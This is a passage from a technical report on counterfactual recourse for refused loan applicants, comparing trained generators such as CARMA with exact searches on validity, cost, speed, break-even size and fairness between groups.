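A trained model also has to extrapolate to people unlike those in its training data, whereas a search starts from the applicant's own features and does not depend on having seen similar people. Cremer and colleagues measured the gaps above on images that the models had trained on, so any loss on unfamiliar cases would add to those gaps. Amos observes that predicting a solution in one go tends to work best when the cases are not too varied and the solutions are predictable. A lender that trains its generator on salaried employees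 and then starts lending to freelancers may find that neither condition holds.

Most generators penalise invalid advice during training but cannot rule it out. Simple constraints are easier to guarantee. Amos describes final layers that move any output to the nearest permitted value. For example, a layer that replaces negative numbers with zero would stop a generator from recommending a cut in savings. This approach does not help with validity, because moving a recommendation that the classifier would refuse to the nearest point it accepts means solving the recourse problem itself, which the lender trained the generator to avoid.

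### Why higher validity costs more

An exact solver can put a recommendation right on the decision boundary. A trained model that targets the boundary will often fall just short of it, so it has to target a point past it.

The loan example gives a sense of the price. Suppose that refused applicants are 4 points short on average, and that a model predicts each person's deficit with a normally distributed error, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of 0.5. It advises them to raise income by enough to cover the predicted deficit plus a margin of m points. Each point requires an income rise of 0.5. The advice works if the prediction error plus m is at least zero, so validity is

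Φ(m / 0.5),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With no margin, half the recommendations fail. For 95% validity, m / 0.5 has to be 1.645, which makes the margin 0.82 points. Since the average deficit is 4, the average cost rises by 21%.

| Validity | Margin (points) | Extra cost | Penalty weight λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0% | 1 |
| 80% | 0.42 | 11% | 2.5 |
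| 90% | 0.64 | 16% | 5 |
| 95% | 0.82 | 21% | 10 |
| 99% | 1.16 | 29% | 50 |
| 99.9% | 1.55 | 39% | 500 |

The last column is the penalty weight that would lead training to choose each margin. As in the earlier training example, the loss is the cost plus λ times any remaining deficit. Raising the margin by a small amount ε adds 0.5ε to everyone's cost and removes λε from the penalty of each person who is still short. Training therefore stops raising the margin when

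λ × (share of people still short) = 0.5.

A weight of 0.75 was enough in the earlier example, where the model knew every deficit exactly. With these prediction errors, a model trained with the same weight would give advice that fails for two-thirds of people. Raising validity from 95% to 99% takes a weight five times as large, and reaching 99.9% takes another tenfold increase. This sensitivity may be one reason Mahajan and colleagues' generator had near-perfect validity in their own tests but as little as 13% in someone else's.

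The average also doesn't show how the proportional increase in cost varies between applicants. A margin of 0.82 points adds about 10% to the cost for someone who is 8 points short, but 82% for someone who is 1 point short. If the model's errors are about the same size for everyone, applicants who were nearly accepted do the most unnecessary work relative to what they needed.

A more accurate model needs a smaller margin. Halving the standard deviation of the error to 0.25 halves the extra cost at 95% validity, to about 10%. However, real errors are unlikely to be normally distributed. Where the best advice switches from one feature to another, a model may be badly wrong about a few people and nearly right about everyone else. Gaining the last few percentage points of validity would then add more cost than the table shows.

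Checking each recommendation raises validity with much less added cost. Suppose the lender uses no margin, runs the classifier on every recommendation and extends any that fail until they just succeed. Everyone then gets valid advice, and the average extra cost is 0.5/√(2π) ≈ 0.20 points, or 5%. This excess comes from people whose deficits the model overestimated, and trimming their recommendations would remove it. The example is the best case for local repair, because it assumes that the model errs only in how far people should move. If the model also chooses the wrong features, extending or trimming the same change does not correct that mistake.

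Some recent generators are trained to balance more than validity and cost. Tan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity*, train a model called DensityFlow, which moves a person's features along a continuous path to the counterfactual. Its loss adds a validity term, a cost term and a penalty for ending up where accepted people are rare, with separate weights on the last two. The cost term is the squared speed summed along the path, so it depends on any detours as well as the distance between the endpoints.

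A threshold determines how rare a counterfactual can be. Tan and colleagues explain that a strict threshold makes different plausible classifiers more likely to all accept the counterfactual, but may require larger changes or put the counterfactual out of reach. They set the threshold indirectly, through the ratio of random noise points to real people in the data used to train the density estimate. A lender that found its advice too demanding would have to work out which of these settings was responsible, and none of them is in units an applicant would recognise.

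If the lender cannot calculate gradients through its classifier, DensityFlow trains against an imitation, which may disagree with the real classifier, as in CounterNet. Tan and colleagues reduce that risk by querying the real classifier at the points where the generator's paths end and adjusting the imitation there.

### How CARMA works

CARMA, the model that Majumdar and Valera tested, accounts for how changing one feature changes others. In the earlier example from Karimi and colleagues, saving 30% of a $75,000 salary explains $22,500 of the applicant's $25,000 balance, and the remaining $2,500 is particular to this applicant. If their salary rises to $85,000, their balance becomes 30% of the new salary, or $25,500, plus the same $2,500, for a total of $28,000.

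Doing this exactly requires the true equations, which lenders rarely have. CARMA instead uses a causal graph, which shows which features affect which others, and ordinary data about people to train a *causal normalizing flow*, a neural network that can run in both directions. Run forwards, it turns a person's features into one hidden number per feature, representing the part of that feature that the other features do not explain. Run backwards, it turns hidden numbers into features and includes the effects of any change on other features. The method assumes that no feature indirectly causes itself and that the graph includes every common cause.

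Two more networks produce the advice. The *mask network* uses the hidden numbers to give each changeable feature a probability of being selected. During training, CARMA draws a yes or no for each feature from these probabilities. This choice has no useful gradient, so the training algorithm uses the drawn choice to produce the advice and the probability to calculate the gradient. The *action network* then takes the hidden numbers and the selected features, and predicts new hidden values for those features. Running the flow backwards gives the counterfactual.

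Training adjusts both networks together to minimise

cost(x, x') + λ Hinge(x') + Σ_k KL(μ_k, p).

The hinge term works as it does in the generator of Mahajan and colleagues, and an automatic procedure balances it against the cost during training. In the last term, μ_k is the probability of selecting feature k, and the penalty grows as μ_k moves away from a preset value p, normally 0.5. The cost is

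(1/K) Σ_j (x_j − x'_j)²,

where K is the number of changeable features and the sum covers only the features that CARMA selects. If a higher salary leads to higher savings, the applicant pays for the salary increase and gets the savings for free.

### How CARMA compared with the search

Majumdar and Valera tested CARMA on seven simulated datasets with known equations, so they could check whether the advice would work. The largest, Loan, imitates the German Credit data. It has seven features, and applicants can change four: education, loan amount, income and savings. They mainly compared CARMA with what they call the oracle, a per-instance search that had the true equations. They also included Mahajan and colleagues' generator, which ignores causal links, under the name DiCE-VAE. The table gives average results for 2,364 refused applicants in Loan, with costs multiplied by 100.

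| Method | Cost | Coverage (%) | Features changed | Acceptance probability | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 6.25 | 100 | 1.88 | 0.63 | 53.6 s |
| CARMA | 6.69 | 99.94 | 2.89 | 0.85 | 1.17 ms |
| DiCE-VAE | 13.32 | 99.98 | 4.00 | 0.96 | 0.48 ms |

When Majumdar and Valera tested CARMA's recommendations under the true equations, 99.95% succeeded, so the errors in its learned causal model reduced validity very little. DiCE-VAE's recommendations had about twice the cost of CARMA's, though part of the difference must come from the causal effects that DiCE-VAE could not use.

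The size of CARMA's extra cost is less certain. In the table, its cost is 6.69 against 6.25 for the oracle, or 7% higher. In the text, Majumdar and Valera give 7.13 and 5.19 for the same dataset, or 37% higher, and do not explain the discrepancy. One pair may come from an earlier round of experiments. Because the cost formula squares each change a person must make, a 7% higher cost corresponds to changes about 3% larger, and a 37% higher cost to changes about 17% larger.

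These figures are also averages over ten training runs. On Loan, the cost varied by 1.36 around its average of 6.69. A lender will use one trained model, and if its cost were 1.36 above average, it would exceed the oracle's by 29%. The lender should therefore train several models and compare them on people who were not in the training data before choosing one.

CARMA's recommendations also changed one more feature per person than the oracle's. The oracle mostly recommended changes to income or loan amount and seldom to education, while CARMA spread its recommendations much more evenly across the four features. For loan amount, the oracle recommended no change for most people and a large cut for some, whereas CARMA recommended a modest cut for most people. This looks like the intermediate recommendations a network produces when it cannot switch sharply from one answer to another.

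CARMA's design may also be partly responsible. The preset value of 0.5 pulls the mask network towards selecting each feature half the time, whether or not the applicant needs to change it. In a separate test, Majumdar and Valera made education three times as costly to change as savings and lowered its preset value to one-sixth. CARMA then targeted education 11% of the time instead of 42%, and the average number of features fell from 2.89 to 2.26. Squaring the changes also favours changing more features, because splitting one large change into two smaller ones lowers the total. In the loan example, raising income by 1 has a squared cost of 1, while moving to (3.8, 2.4) has a squared cost of 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8, though an applicant might prefer to make only one change.

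CARMA did as well with half the Loan training data, about 2,245 people, as with all of it. With only 225 or 450 people, the cost was at its highest and varied more between runs, but average validity stayed close to 100%, so a lender that monitored only validity would have missed the increase in cost. Replacing the flow with a less accurate causal model also raised the cost of the advice and the number of features it changed, with validity still around 99%.

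The test applicants came from the same equations as the training data, and CARMA had the correct causal graph. The results therefore don't show how well it would work for people unlike those in the training data, or for a lender whose causal graph is wrong.

### How good the oracle was

The results for all seven datasets show that the oracle's costs were not the lowest possible. In the six small datasets, people can change three features. In "chain", each of these affects the next. In "collider", two of them affect the third, and "triangle" combines both patterns.

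| Dataset | Oracle's cost | CARMA's cost | Difference | Oracle's acceptance probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle, linear | 11.62 | 11.36 | −2% | 0.59 |
| Collider, linear | 9.99 | 10.36 | +4% | 0.54 |
| Chain, linear | 10.39 | 10.62 | +2% | 0.55 |
| Triangle, non-linear | 9.82 | 8.95 | −9% | 0.72 |
| Collider, non-linear | 3.91 | 4.19 | +7% | 0.58 |
| Chain, non-linear | 9.74 | 11.81 | +21% | 0.65 |
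| Loan | 6.25 | 6.69 | +7% | 0.63 |

CARMA's average cost was lower than the oracle's on both triangle datasets. This would be impossible if the oracle had found everyone's cheapest option and both methods had given valid advice to the same people. CARMA failed for a few people, but on the non-linear triangle this was only about one in a thousand, far too few to explain a 9% difference.

The explanation is in the paper's appendix. The oracle tries combinations of values from a grid, with 25 evenly spaced values for each feature in the small datasets and 15 in Loan. For each person, the grid covers twice the feature's full range, so neighbouring values in Loan are about a seventh of the full range apart. CARMA can recommend a change of any amount, but the oracle can only recommend values on the grid. If the lowest-cost change falls between two of those values, the applicant has to change more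 than necessary, as with a coarse grid in the integer program of Ustun and colleagues.

The acceptance probabilities support this explanation. When features can vary continuously, the lowest-cost valid counterfactual normally lies on the decision boundary, where a classifier of this kind gives a probability of 0.5. The oracle's average probabilities ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, so it must have sent many people past the boundary. It overshot most on the non-linear triangle, where CARMA beat it by the most. Among the three linear datasets, it also overshot most on the triangle, the only one where CARMA's cost was lower.

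CARMA's true amortisation gap on Loan is therefore probably larger than the table suggests, but these results don't show how much larger. A finer grid would give a better estimate but take much more computation. With 15 values for each of four features, plus the option of leaving each one unchanged, the oracle already searches 16⁴ = 65,536 combinations. Doubling the number of values would give about fourteen times as many. It would take less computation to keep the best grid answer for each person and shrink its changes by bisection, as DASH does at the end of its search. This would remove much of the overshoot, though it would not prove the result optimal.

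The coarse grid may also explain part of the difference in the number of features changed. The grid often doesn't include a small change to each of three features, so the oracle has to make one or two larger changes instead.

### Why published comparisons are unreliable

Treating an approximate benchmark as exact usually makes a trained model look better than it is. Other faults can favour either side.

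Some comparisons use different classifiers for different methods, as Verma and colleagues did with FastAR and MACE, and Sabu and colleagues did with PAR and LiCE. The classifier determines how far everyone has to move, so it can easily matter more than the method. In the loan example, suppose that a second lender requires one more point than the first. Applicants who are 4 points short on average with the first lender are 5 points short with the second, so the average cost of the same method's advice is 25% higher.

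A study's average cost also depends on how it treats failures. Guo and colleagues' results for CounterNet average cost over everyone. Measured that way, the model that predicts deficits with no margin has an average cost equal to the true minimum, so its advice looks perfect even though half of it fails. Averaged over only the people for whom the advice works, its cost is 10% above the average minimum, because the model overestimated their deficits.

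Averaging cost over successes alone can be just as misleading when methods succeed for different people. Suppose a search finishes in time for only the 60 easiest of every 100 applicants, at an average cost of 2. A generator helps all 100, at an average cost of 2.2 for those 60 and 6 for the other 40. The generator's overall average is 3.72, nearly twice the search's, although its average is only 10% higher for the people both methods helped.

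The same average gap can also result from very different outcomes for individuals. If everyone's best option costs the same, a gap of 7% could mean that everyone does 7% more than necessary, or that 93% of people get the best advice and the rest do twice as much as they need to. A lender might accept a model that did the first and reject one that did the second. To distinguish them, researchers would have to report how the extra cost varies between people, for example by giving the level that 95% of applicants stay below.

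A fair test would give both methods the same classifier, people, cost function and constraints. It would then compare the cost of each recommendation with the proven minimum, or with the solver's lower bound if the solver runs out of time. Pal and colleagues already have proven minimum costs for 3,448 cases, and running a trained generator on those cases would give a much better estimate of the amortisation gap than any of the comparisons above.

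### Whether a lower cost means less effort

A measurement of extra cost is only as meaningful as the cost function it uses. Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues (2026) argue in *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse* that nobody had seriously tested these functions both computationally and against human judgement. They propose four measures of whether popular cost functions meet the minimum requirements for a meaningful distance.

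The approach that did best in their experiments was to learn costs from comparisons, using the *Bradley–Terry model*. Someone looks at two recommendations and decides which would be harder to follow. The model then gives each recommendation A a cost c(A), so that the probability of judging A harder than B is

e^c(A) / (e^c(A) + e^c(B)).

If people choose A three times out of four, its cost is higher than B's by ln 3 ≈ 1.1. This approach did best only when Kenny and colleagues expanded it by using large language models instead of people to make comparisons. That is practical because collecting enough human judgements would be slow and expensive. But the resulting costs reflect a language model's estimates of what applicants find hard, and applicants might not agree with them.

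A poor cost function can do more harm than amortisation. In the loan example, an exact solver that minimises total change recommends that the applicant at (3, 2) raise income by 1 rather than savings by 2. If a unit of income is actually three times as hard for this person to gain as a unit of savings, the recommendation takes 3 units of effort when 2 would have been enough. That is 50% more effort than necessary, even though the recommendation is provably optimal under the solver's cost function. A generator that came within 7% of the solver's cost would add a much smaller error. However, a generator trained on the same cost function would have the same fault as well as its own errors.

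Karimi and colleagues add the more basic objection that the distance between two sets of features need not match the effort of getting from one to the other. Keeping a feature the same counts as zero distance, but it may take effort if something else would otherwise change it. They also prove that making exactly the changes listed in a counterfactual is in general guaranteed to produce that counterfactual only if none of the changed features affects any others. In one of their examples, farmers who want a higher rice yield can choose where to put the paddy. A counterfactual might recommend higher ground with everything else unchanged, but every 100 metres of height lowers the temperature by about 1°C, so the farmers could follow the advice and see no improvement. A study that checks only the listed features would still count that recommendation as valid.

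Better cost functions might strengthen the case for trained models. Majumdar and Valera point out that CARMA can train on more complex costs as long as it can calculate their gradients. A neural network that has learned costs from comparisons would meet that condition. The integer program of Ustun and colleagues adds up a separate cost for each feature, so it cannot directly represent that studying for a degree is harder for someone who is also working longer hours. A lender whose cost function includes such interactions would have to either simplify it to get an exact answer from the integer program or accept an approximate answer from a trained model.

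## How much time is saved, and when the saving matters

A lender that accepts less accurate advice from a trained model does so to save time. The model saves time on each applicant but takes time to train, so whether the lender saves time overall depends on how many people it has to advise.

### The break-even size

Suppose that training takes T seconds, a search takes s seconds per person on average, and the trained model takes p seconds per person. Advising N people takes Ns seconds by search and T + Np seconds with the model. The totals are equal when N reaches the *break-even size*,

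N* = T / (s − p).

Above the break-even population size, training a model and running it takes less total time than searching separately for each person. If the search is at least as fast per person as the trained model, training saves no time at any population size.

The number of people needed before training saves time, N*, depends heavily on the per-instance search used as the alternative. Suppose that training takes an hour. On the Loan dataset, CARMA took 1.17 milliseconds per person, and the exhaustive search that Majumdar and Valera compared it with took 53.6 seconds. N* is then just over 67, so training saves time from the 68th person. If the alternative is DASH, with its median of 0.061 seconds, N* is about 60,000. The CARMA and DASH times come from different problems, so this comparison only illustrates how much N* can vary and does not show that a lender choosing between the two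 needs 60,000 applicants.

Times from a single study allow a fairer comparison. Verma and colleagues timed FastAR and several searches on three datasets. The table shows roughly how many people FastAR would have to advise before the time it saves makes up for one hour of training. DiCE-Genetic evolves a set of candidates, and Prototypes uses typical examples of accepted people to guide its search. The column headings show how many people needed recourse.

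| Alternative | German Credit (257) | Adult (7,229) | Credit Default (5,363) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE-Gradient | 510 | 60 | 8 |
| Prototypes | 140 | 125 | 130 |
| DiCE-Genetic | 2,200 | 1,050 | 1,020 |
| DiCE-Random | 36,000 | 17,600 | 10,600 |

Counting an hour of training, FastAR would have been faster than DiCE-Gradient on the two larger datasets but not on German Credit, which had too few people to make up for the training time. It would not have been faster than DiCE-Random on any of the three, although people would have had to change much more to follow DiCE-Random's advice.

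Even the same search method can take very different amounts of time in different studies. The method of Wachter and colleagues took 1.43 seconds per person in the CounterNet experiments on the Adult dataset. In *Robust to Which Model Change?* (2026), which compares methods designed to survive changes to the classifier, it took an average of 0.0058 seconds. An hour spent training a generator as fast as CounterNet would save time overall only beyond about 2,500 people at the first search speed and 700,000 at the second. The data, classifiers and hardware all differed, so a lender should time a search on its own system before concluding that it needs a generator.

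The formula also requires mean times, because the lender has to finish the slow cases too. A median can greatly understate the total. In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, a method called RNCE had a median time of 0.0007 seconds and a mean of 0.262 seconds. Its first request for each classifier builds a set of candidates that later requests reuse. Multiplying the median by the 3,093 requests gives about two seconds, but the requests actually took over thirteen minutes. Sabu and colleagues report medians for PAR, and Pal and colleagues report them for DASH, so a lender cannot safely multiply either figure by its number of applicants.

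### Training and tuning time

Published comparisons often leave out T. The times in *Robust to Which Model Change?* explicitly exclude training. *AVCG* (2026) reports that its trained generator takes about 0.001 seconds on Adult, compared with 0.04 seconds for a gradient search. At those speeds, the generator would have to serve about 92,000 people to make up for each hour of training. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) describes the training time of its counterfactual generator as "highly manageable" and says it grows with the number of classes. This generator was over 100 times faster than the fastest alternative, but that ratio alone is not enough to calculate a break-even size.

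Mahajan and colleagues included training time when they found that their generator became faster than CEM at about forty people. Li and colleagues also included training in their totals for time series, but they counted only the reinforcement-learning stage. Their method also needs a trained autoencoder, so its break-even size is larger than those totals imply.

Majumdar and Valera report the hardware and settings for CARMA but not the training time, which can be roughly estimated from the settings. The Loan training data contained about 4,500 refused applicants, and training passed through them 450 times in batches of 256, or about 8,100 updates. If each update took a hundredth of a second, training would take 81 seconds, and CARMA's total time, including training, would be lower than the exhaustive search's from the second applicant onward.

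Tuning would take much longer. Majumdar and Valera used an automatic search to choose the learning rate, network sizes, batch size, margin and other settings, with five training runs for each combination. A search over 100 combinations would need 500 runs, or about eleven hours at the same speed, and would raise the break-even size to about 760. The update time and the number of combinations are guesses, but tuning could easily account for most of T, and a lender that omitted it would greatly underestimate the time needed to produce its first generator.

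T should not include the time taken to train the causal model that CARMA needs, which Majumdar and Valera fitted to 20,000 simulated people. A search would also need a causal model if the lender did not know the true equations, so that time cancels out in the comparison.

### Replacing the classifier

A generator learns the decision boundary of one classifier. If the lender replaces the classifier k times and trains a new generator each time, it pays for training k + 1 times, and the break-even size for the whole period becomes

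N* = (k + 1) T / (s − p).

A lender that introduces a new classifier every month has twelve in a year, counting the first and its eleven replacements. If each requires an hour of training, the lender needs about 800 refused applicants a year to save time over the 53.6-second search, or about 720,000 to save time over a search that takes 0.061 seconds. A large lender may have that many, but a small one almost certainly won't.

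After training the first generator, the lender can reduce T by keeping the old settings instead of tuning again, and by starting from the old generator's weights, which should help if the new classifier's decision boundary is close to the old one. It could also keep using the old generator for a while and check every recommendation against the new classifier, but more recommendations would fail, and the lender would have to run more searches to replace them.

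Retraining also causes a delay, and the lender will have no reliable advice to send if the new classifier goes into use before the new generator is ready. This is easy to avoid with monthly updates but much harder if the classifier learns continuously from new cases. Chuang and colleagues warn that in that case long training times could prevent a company from using amortised methods at all. A search needs no retraining and can use the new classifier immediately.

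### One million refused applicants

Suppose a lender has to advise a million refused applicants, and its problem resembles CARMA's Loan dataset. At 53.58 seconds per applicant, the exhaustive search would take about 620 days on one machine. CARMA would take about 20 minutes once trained.

CARMA returned valid advice for 99.94% of people, so 600 of the million would get none. Sending those 600 to the search would add about nine hours. The combined method would still be far faster than searching for everyone, but the search would take up over 96% of the running time to handle 0.06% of the applicants. The total is also sensitive to coverage. The 99.94% is an average over ten training runs, and at 99.84% the search would handle 1,600 people and take about a day.

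In general, if the lender sends a share φ of people to the search, the speed-up over searching for everyone is

1 / (p/s + φ),

which can never exceed 1/φ. CARMA alone is about 46,000 times as fast as the search, but the combined method is only about 1,600 times as fast. If 5% of people needed a search, the speed-up would be at most 20, even with a generator that took no time at all. For a lender that checks its advice and sends failures to a solver, improving coverage can therefore save much more time than making the generator faster.

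A real lender could not reproduce this calculation exactly, because the search used the true causal equations. The lender would have to search with a learned causal model, which might be slower or faster. Neither method would then be certain to give advice that works in practice.

The lender can also shorten the 620 days by dividing the work among any number of machines, because each applicant's problem is separate. With 620 machines the work would take a day, and with 21 it would take a month. If the refusals arrived evenly over a year, there would be about 2,740 a day, and two machines could keep up.

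The computing need not be expensive either. If each search uses one processor core and a core costs five cents an hour to rent, the whole job costs about $750, or less than a tenth of a cent per applicant. Few lenders would accept worse advice to save that little. A slower solver can cost far more. MACE averaged 44,470 seconds per person for a small neural network on the Adult dataset, which would cost about 62 cents per person at the same price, or over $600,000 for a million people.

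More machines shorten the queue, but they do not automatically shorten the search for each applicant. An exhaustive search is easy to split because different cores can test different combinations. With perfect division among 64 cores, the 53.6 seconds would fall to less than one second, with the same total computing time. Branch and bound is harder to divide evenly because it is not known in advance which branches will take longest. A lender using branch and bound may therefore be able to afford advice for every applicant but be unable to provide it immediately.

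### Whether the applicant needs an immediate answer

Majumdar and Valera argue that if a lender refuses people instantly, it should also tell them instantly how to reverse the decision. This makes most sense when the applicant can act at once. For example, someone who could get approval by asking for £9,000 less may want to change the application before closing the page, and might otherwise go to a more expensive lender. But an applicant who has to save for a year loses very little if the advice arrives the next morning.

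On the Loan dataset, the exhaustive search recommended changing the loan amount for about 60% of people and income for about 80%, so changing only the loan amount was the easiest plan for at most a fifth. Some of the others could perhaps have got approval by asking for a much smaller loan, and real applicants may differ from these simulated ones. A lender could estimate from its own data how many people have an option they can take immediately, before deciding how much accuracy to give up for an instant answer.

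Chuang and colleagues recommend choosing a method partly by how much delay its users can tolerate. They contrast self-driving systems, which need explanations almost immediately, with medical diagnosis, which can wait longer. Most loan advice seems closer to medical diagnosis. An applicant may well prefer to wait ten minutes for a recommendation that saves them a month of work.

United States law also leaves plenty of time. Under section 1002.9 of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them within 60 days. If the applicant asks, the lender has another 30 days to reply. A lender that refuses an applicant within a second could therefore spend almost a month computing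 what to put in the notice.

This deadline applies to reasons, but Regulation B does not require lenders to provide recourse, whether instant or slow. Under the official commentary, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant has lived at their address for too short a time, or how much longer they would need to stay. A lender that added recommended changes to the notice, as Ustun and colleagues propose, could use the same 30 days to prepare both the reasons and the changes.

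### Letting applicants revise their advice

Speed matters more when people want to try several plans. If an applicant changes their constraints ten times and each search takes 53.6 seconds, they spend about nine minutes waiting. Because each applicant makes ten requests, a generator that breaks even at 68 requests does so after only seven such applicants.

*GAM COACH* (Wang, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool for this kind of use. An applicant can mark a feature as easy or hard to change, restrict its range, and limit how many features a plan may change. The tool then produces new plans that meet these preferences. In a study with 41 online workers who imagined applying for a loan, participants found the tool useful and preferred personalised plans to generic ones. People with a real loan at stake might behave differently, but the result suggests that fast revision has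 some value.

*GAM COACH* does not use a trained generator. It solves an integer program for each request, which is practical because its classifier has a simple structure. The classifier divides each feature into ranges, gives each range a score and adds up the scores, with further adjustments for some pairs of features. As in the program of Ustun and colleagues, a 0-or-1 variable v marks each change in the plan. For a pair of features, a further variable z has to equal 1 exactly when both changes are in the plan. Three linear constraints are enough to ensure this:

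z ≤ v₁

z ≤ v₂

z ≥ v₁ + v₂ − 1.

The solver can handle interactions between features and still find the lowest-cost plan. Wang and colleagues report that this type of classifier performs about as well as more complex models on tabular data. A lender that wants interactive advice could switch to such a classifier instead of giving up exact search.

The tool also runs in the applicant's web browser and needs no dedicated server. Each applicant's computer does its own search, so the lender doesn't have to run one for every applicant. However, the lender has to send its scoring rules to the browser, where people can inspect them, and many lenders would probably refuse to do that.

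A generator could respond just as quickly, but it may need retraining, as PAR does, before it can handle a new constraint. A search can include the constraint in the next request.

### Auditing a whole population

An auditor may want to compute recourse for everyone to see whether one group has to do more than another to get approved. Majumdar and Valera suggest that CARMA could make such audits practical for large populations. Only the total time matters here, because nobody is waiting for an individual answer. That total can be large, since an auditor may want to repeat the work for several candidate classifiers. For nine classifiers and 30,000 people, the auditor would have to solve up to 270,000 problems. That many would take seven and a half hours at 0.1 seconds each, or 167 days at 53.6 seconds each. A generator would be much faster than the slower search, though the auditor would have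 to train one for each classifier.

An audit of average effort, however, needs only a random sample of applicants. The slower search could process 10,000 of them in about six days on one machine. If the standard deviation of effort equals its mean, the standard error of the average would be 1% of the mean. A group that makes up 1% of applicants would have about 100 people in the sample, and the standard error for that group would be about 10%, so the auditor should sample more heavily from small groups.

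Using a generator alone could also give the wrong answer about fairness. Suppose two groups need the same effort on average, but the generator recommends 5% more effort than necessary for one and 20% more for the other, perhaps because it was trained on fewer examples of the second group. The audit would show the second group needing about 14% more effort than the first, and the auditor might blame the classifier for a difference the generator created. To correct this, the auditor can solve a sample from each group exactly, measure the generator's average excess in that sample, and subtract it from the generator's average for the whole group.

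## What changes when a whole population receives and follows the advice

Uneven errors in a generator can mislead an auditor, but they matter more to the people who act on the advice. Suppose that a lender refuses a million applicants, 95% of them from one group and 5% from another. Its generator's recommendations are valid for 99% of the large group and 80% of the small one. Overall validity is

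0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 80% ≈ 98%,

which looks excellent. But the advice fails for 9,500 people in the large group and 10,000 in the small one, so a twentieth of the applicants receive more than half of the bad advice.

### Why small groups may get worse advice

A generator learns from examples, and a small group supplies few of them. Training doesn't correct for this because it minimises only the average loss. A lender that cares how failures are distributed would have to add that preference to the training loss.

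The earlier margin calculation gives one way such a gap could arise. Suppose the generator adds the same margin to everyone's advice, and its errors in predicting people's deficits have a standard deviation of 0.25 points for the large group and 0.69 for the small one. A margin of 0.58 points then produces the 99% and 80% above. To reach 99% in the small group as well, the lender would have to raise that group's margin to about 1.6 points, and people in it would have to do nearly three times as much extra work as those in the large group.

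If the lender checks every recommendation and sends the failures to an exact solver, it can close most of the gap in validity between the two groups, but a gap in cost remains. Recommendations that pass the check overshoot by an average of 0.59 points in the large group and 0.82 in the small one, because the small group's errors are larger in both directions.

### What tests on groups have found

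In November 2026, *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* reported 3,357 recommendations for people from advantaged and disadvantaged groups. The study trained logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees on five datasets. It defined the groups by sex, by sex and marital status, by age, or by length of credit history, depending on the dataset. For each combination of dataset, classifier and search method (What-If, NICE or MOC), it sampled up to 50 refused people from each group.

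Every recommendation was valid, so any unfairness lay in how much people had to change. For each measure of effort, the study defined the gap as

max(0, average for the disadvantaged group − average for the advantaged group).

The search method affected this gap more clearly than the type of classifier did. What-If placed significantly more of the burden on disadvantaged groups, while MOC's gaps in distance and number of changed features were close to zero. This is probably because What-If can only send someone to the position of a real accepted person, and if few people like them were accepted, the nearest one may be far away. MOC can construct a closer counterfactual that matches nobody in the data. Differences between classifiers were not statistically significant (p = 0.058 for distance), but with only five datasets the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

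Making the classifier's decisions fairer did not reliably make recourse fairer. One common correction gives more weight in training to groups with fewer favourable outcomes. With logistic regression on Taiwanese credit-card data, it raised women's approval rate among good borrowers from 73% of men's to 91%. But across the study, it also raised the average gap in distance from 0.0076 to 0.0121, on a scale from 0 to 1. Another correction, which resamples people near the decision boundary, more than halved the average gap in how far past the boundary people had to go. However, the differences between corrections on that measure were not statistically significant.

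These gaps are small, and the formula exaggerates them. It replaces every negative difference with zero, so random positive and negative differences can't cancel out. Two groups that needed the same effort would still appear to have a small gap. The problem is worst for German Credit, which had only 14 refused people in the disadvantaged group and 22 in the other.

All three methods run a new search for each person, so the study provides no direct evidence about trained models, but its explanation for What-If's gap could apply to some of them. GenRe learns by pairing refused people with accepted ones, and PAR uses a summary of nearby accepted examples. If few accepted people are near a group, either model might learn to recommend larger changes than the group's members need. This is an inference from how the models work, and a test by group could disprove it.

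*From Universal to Individualized Actionability* comes closer to such a test. It extends CARMA, the trained causal model, to take account of what each person can change. The new version, iCARMA, asks applicants for this information before it recommends anything. They can rule features out entirely, and they can also rank or score the remaining features by difficulty. The cost for person u then becomes

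cost_u = Σ_i w_ui × cost of changing feature i,

where the sum covers only features that person can change and w_ui is larger for features they find harder.

Validity and plausibility fell substantially for both amortised and per-instance methods when some features were ruled out. Difficulty weights did less damage, though iCARMA still sometimes recommended changing the features people least wanted to change. The study also found that the cost and plausibility of recourse differed between social groups. An audit can miss these differences if it assumes that everyone can change the same features.

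In the loan example, an applicant who is 2 points short can raise income by 1 or savings by 2. If everyone could raise their income, two groups of such applicants would both have an average cost of 1. But if 10% of one group and 30% of the other cannot raise their income and have to save instead, the average costs are 1.1 and 1.3. The second group's average is 18% higher, and we would miss this difference if we assumed everyone could raise their income.

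An exact solver would find the same difference in cost between groups, because the difference comes from people's circumstances. To measure how much a generator adds, researchers would have to subtract each person's lowest possible cost from the cost of the generator's recommendation and compare the remainders between groups.

### When the lender updates its classifier

The counterfactual that requires the least effort usually lies on the decision boundary, so a small change to the model can invalidate it. In the loan example, the applicant at (3, 2) raises income to 4, and the score of 2 × income + savings − 10 reaches exactly zero. If the lender has meanwhile reduced the weight on income from 2 to 1.9, the score is −0.4 and the applicant is refused the loan despite doing everything the lender advised.

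A generator that tends to overshoot could help here. If it had recommended an income of 4.3, the applicant would have scored 0.17 under the new classifier. Majumdar and Valera suggest that overshooting may make CARMA's advice more robust than the oracle's to small changes in people's features, since its average acceptance probability on the Loan data was 0.85, against 0.63 for the oracle's. They leave testing this to future work. Even if they are right, 0.85 is an average, and a minority of applicants could still end up close to the boundary after following the advice.

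Sabu and colleagues tested the counterfactuals on a changed classifier and conclude that LiCE's often fail while PAR's remain stable. Their evidence is the average score that the alternative classifier gives each method's counterfactuals, which is a poor substitute for the share it accepts. An average of 0.75 could mean that everyone scores 0.75, or that 70% score 0.95 and the rest score 0.28. With an approval threshold of 0.5, everyone would get the loan in the first case, but only 70% would in the second.

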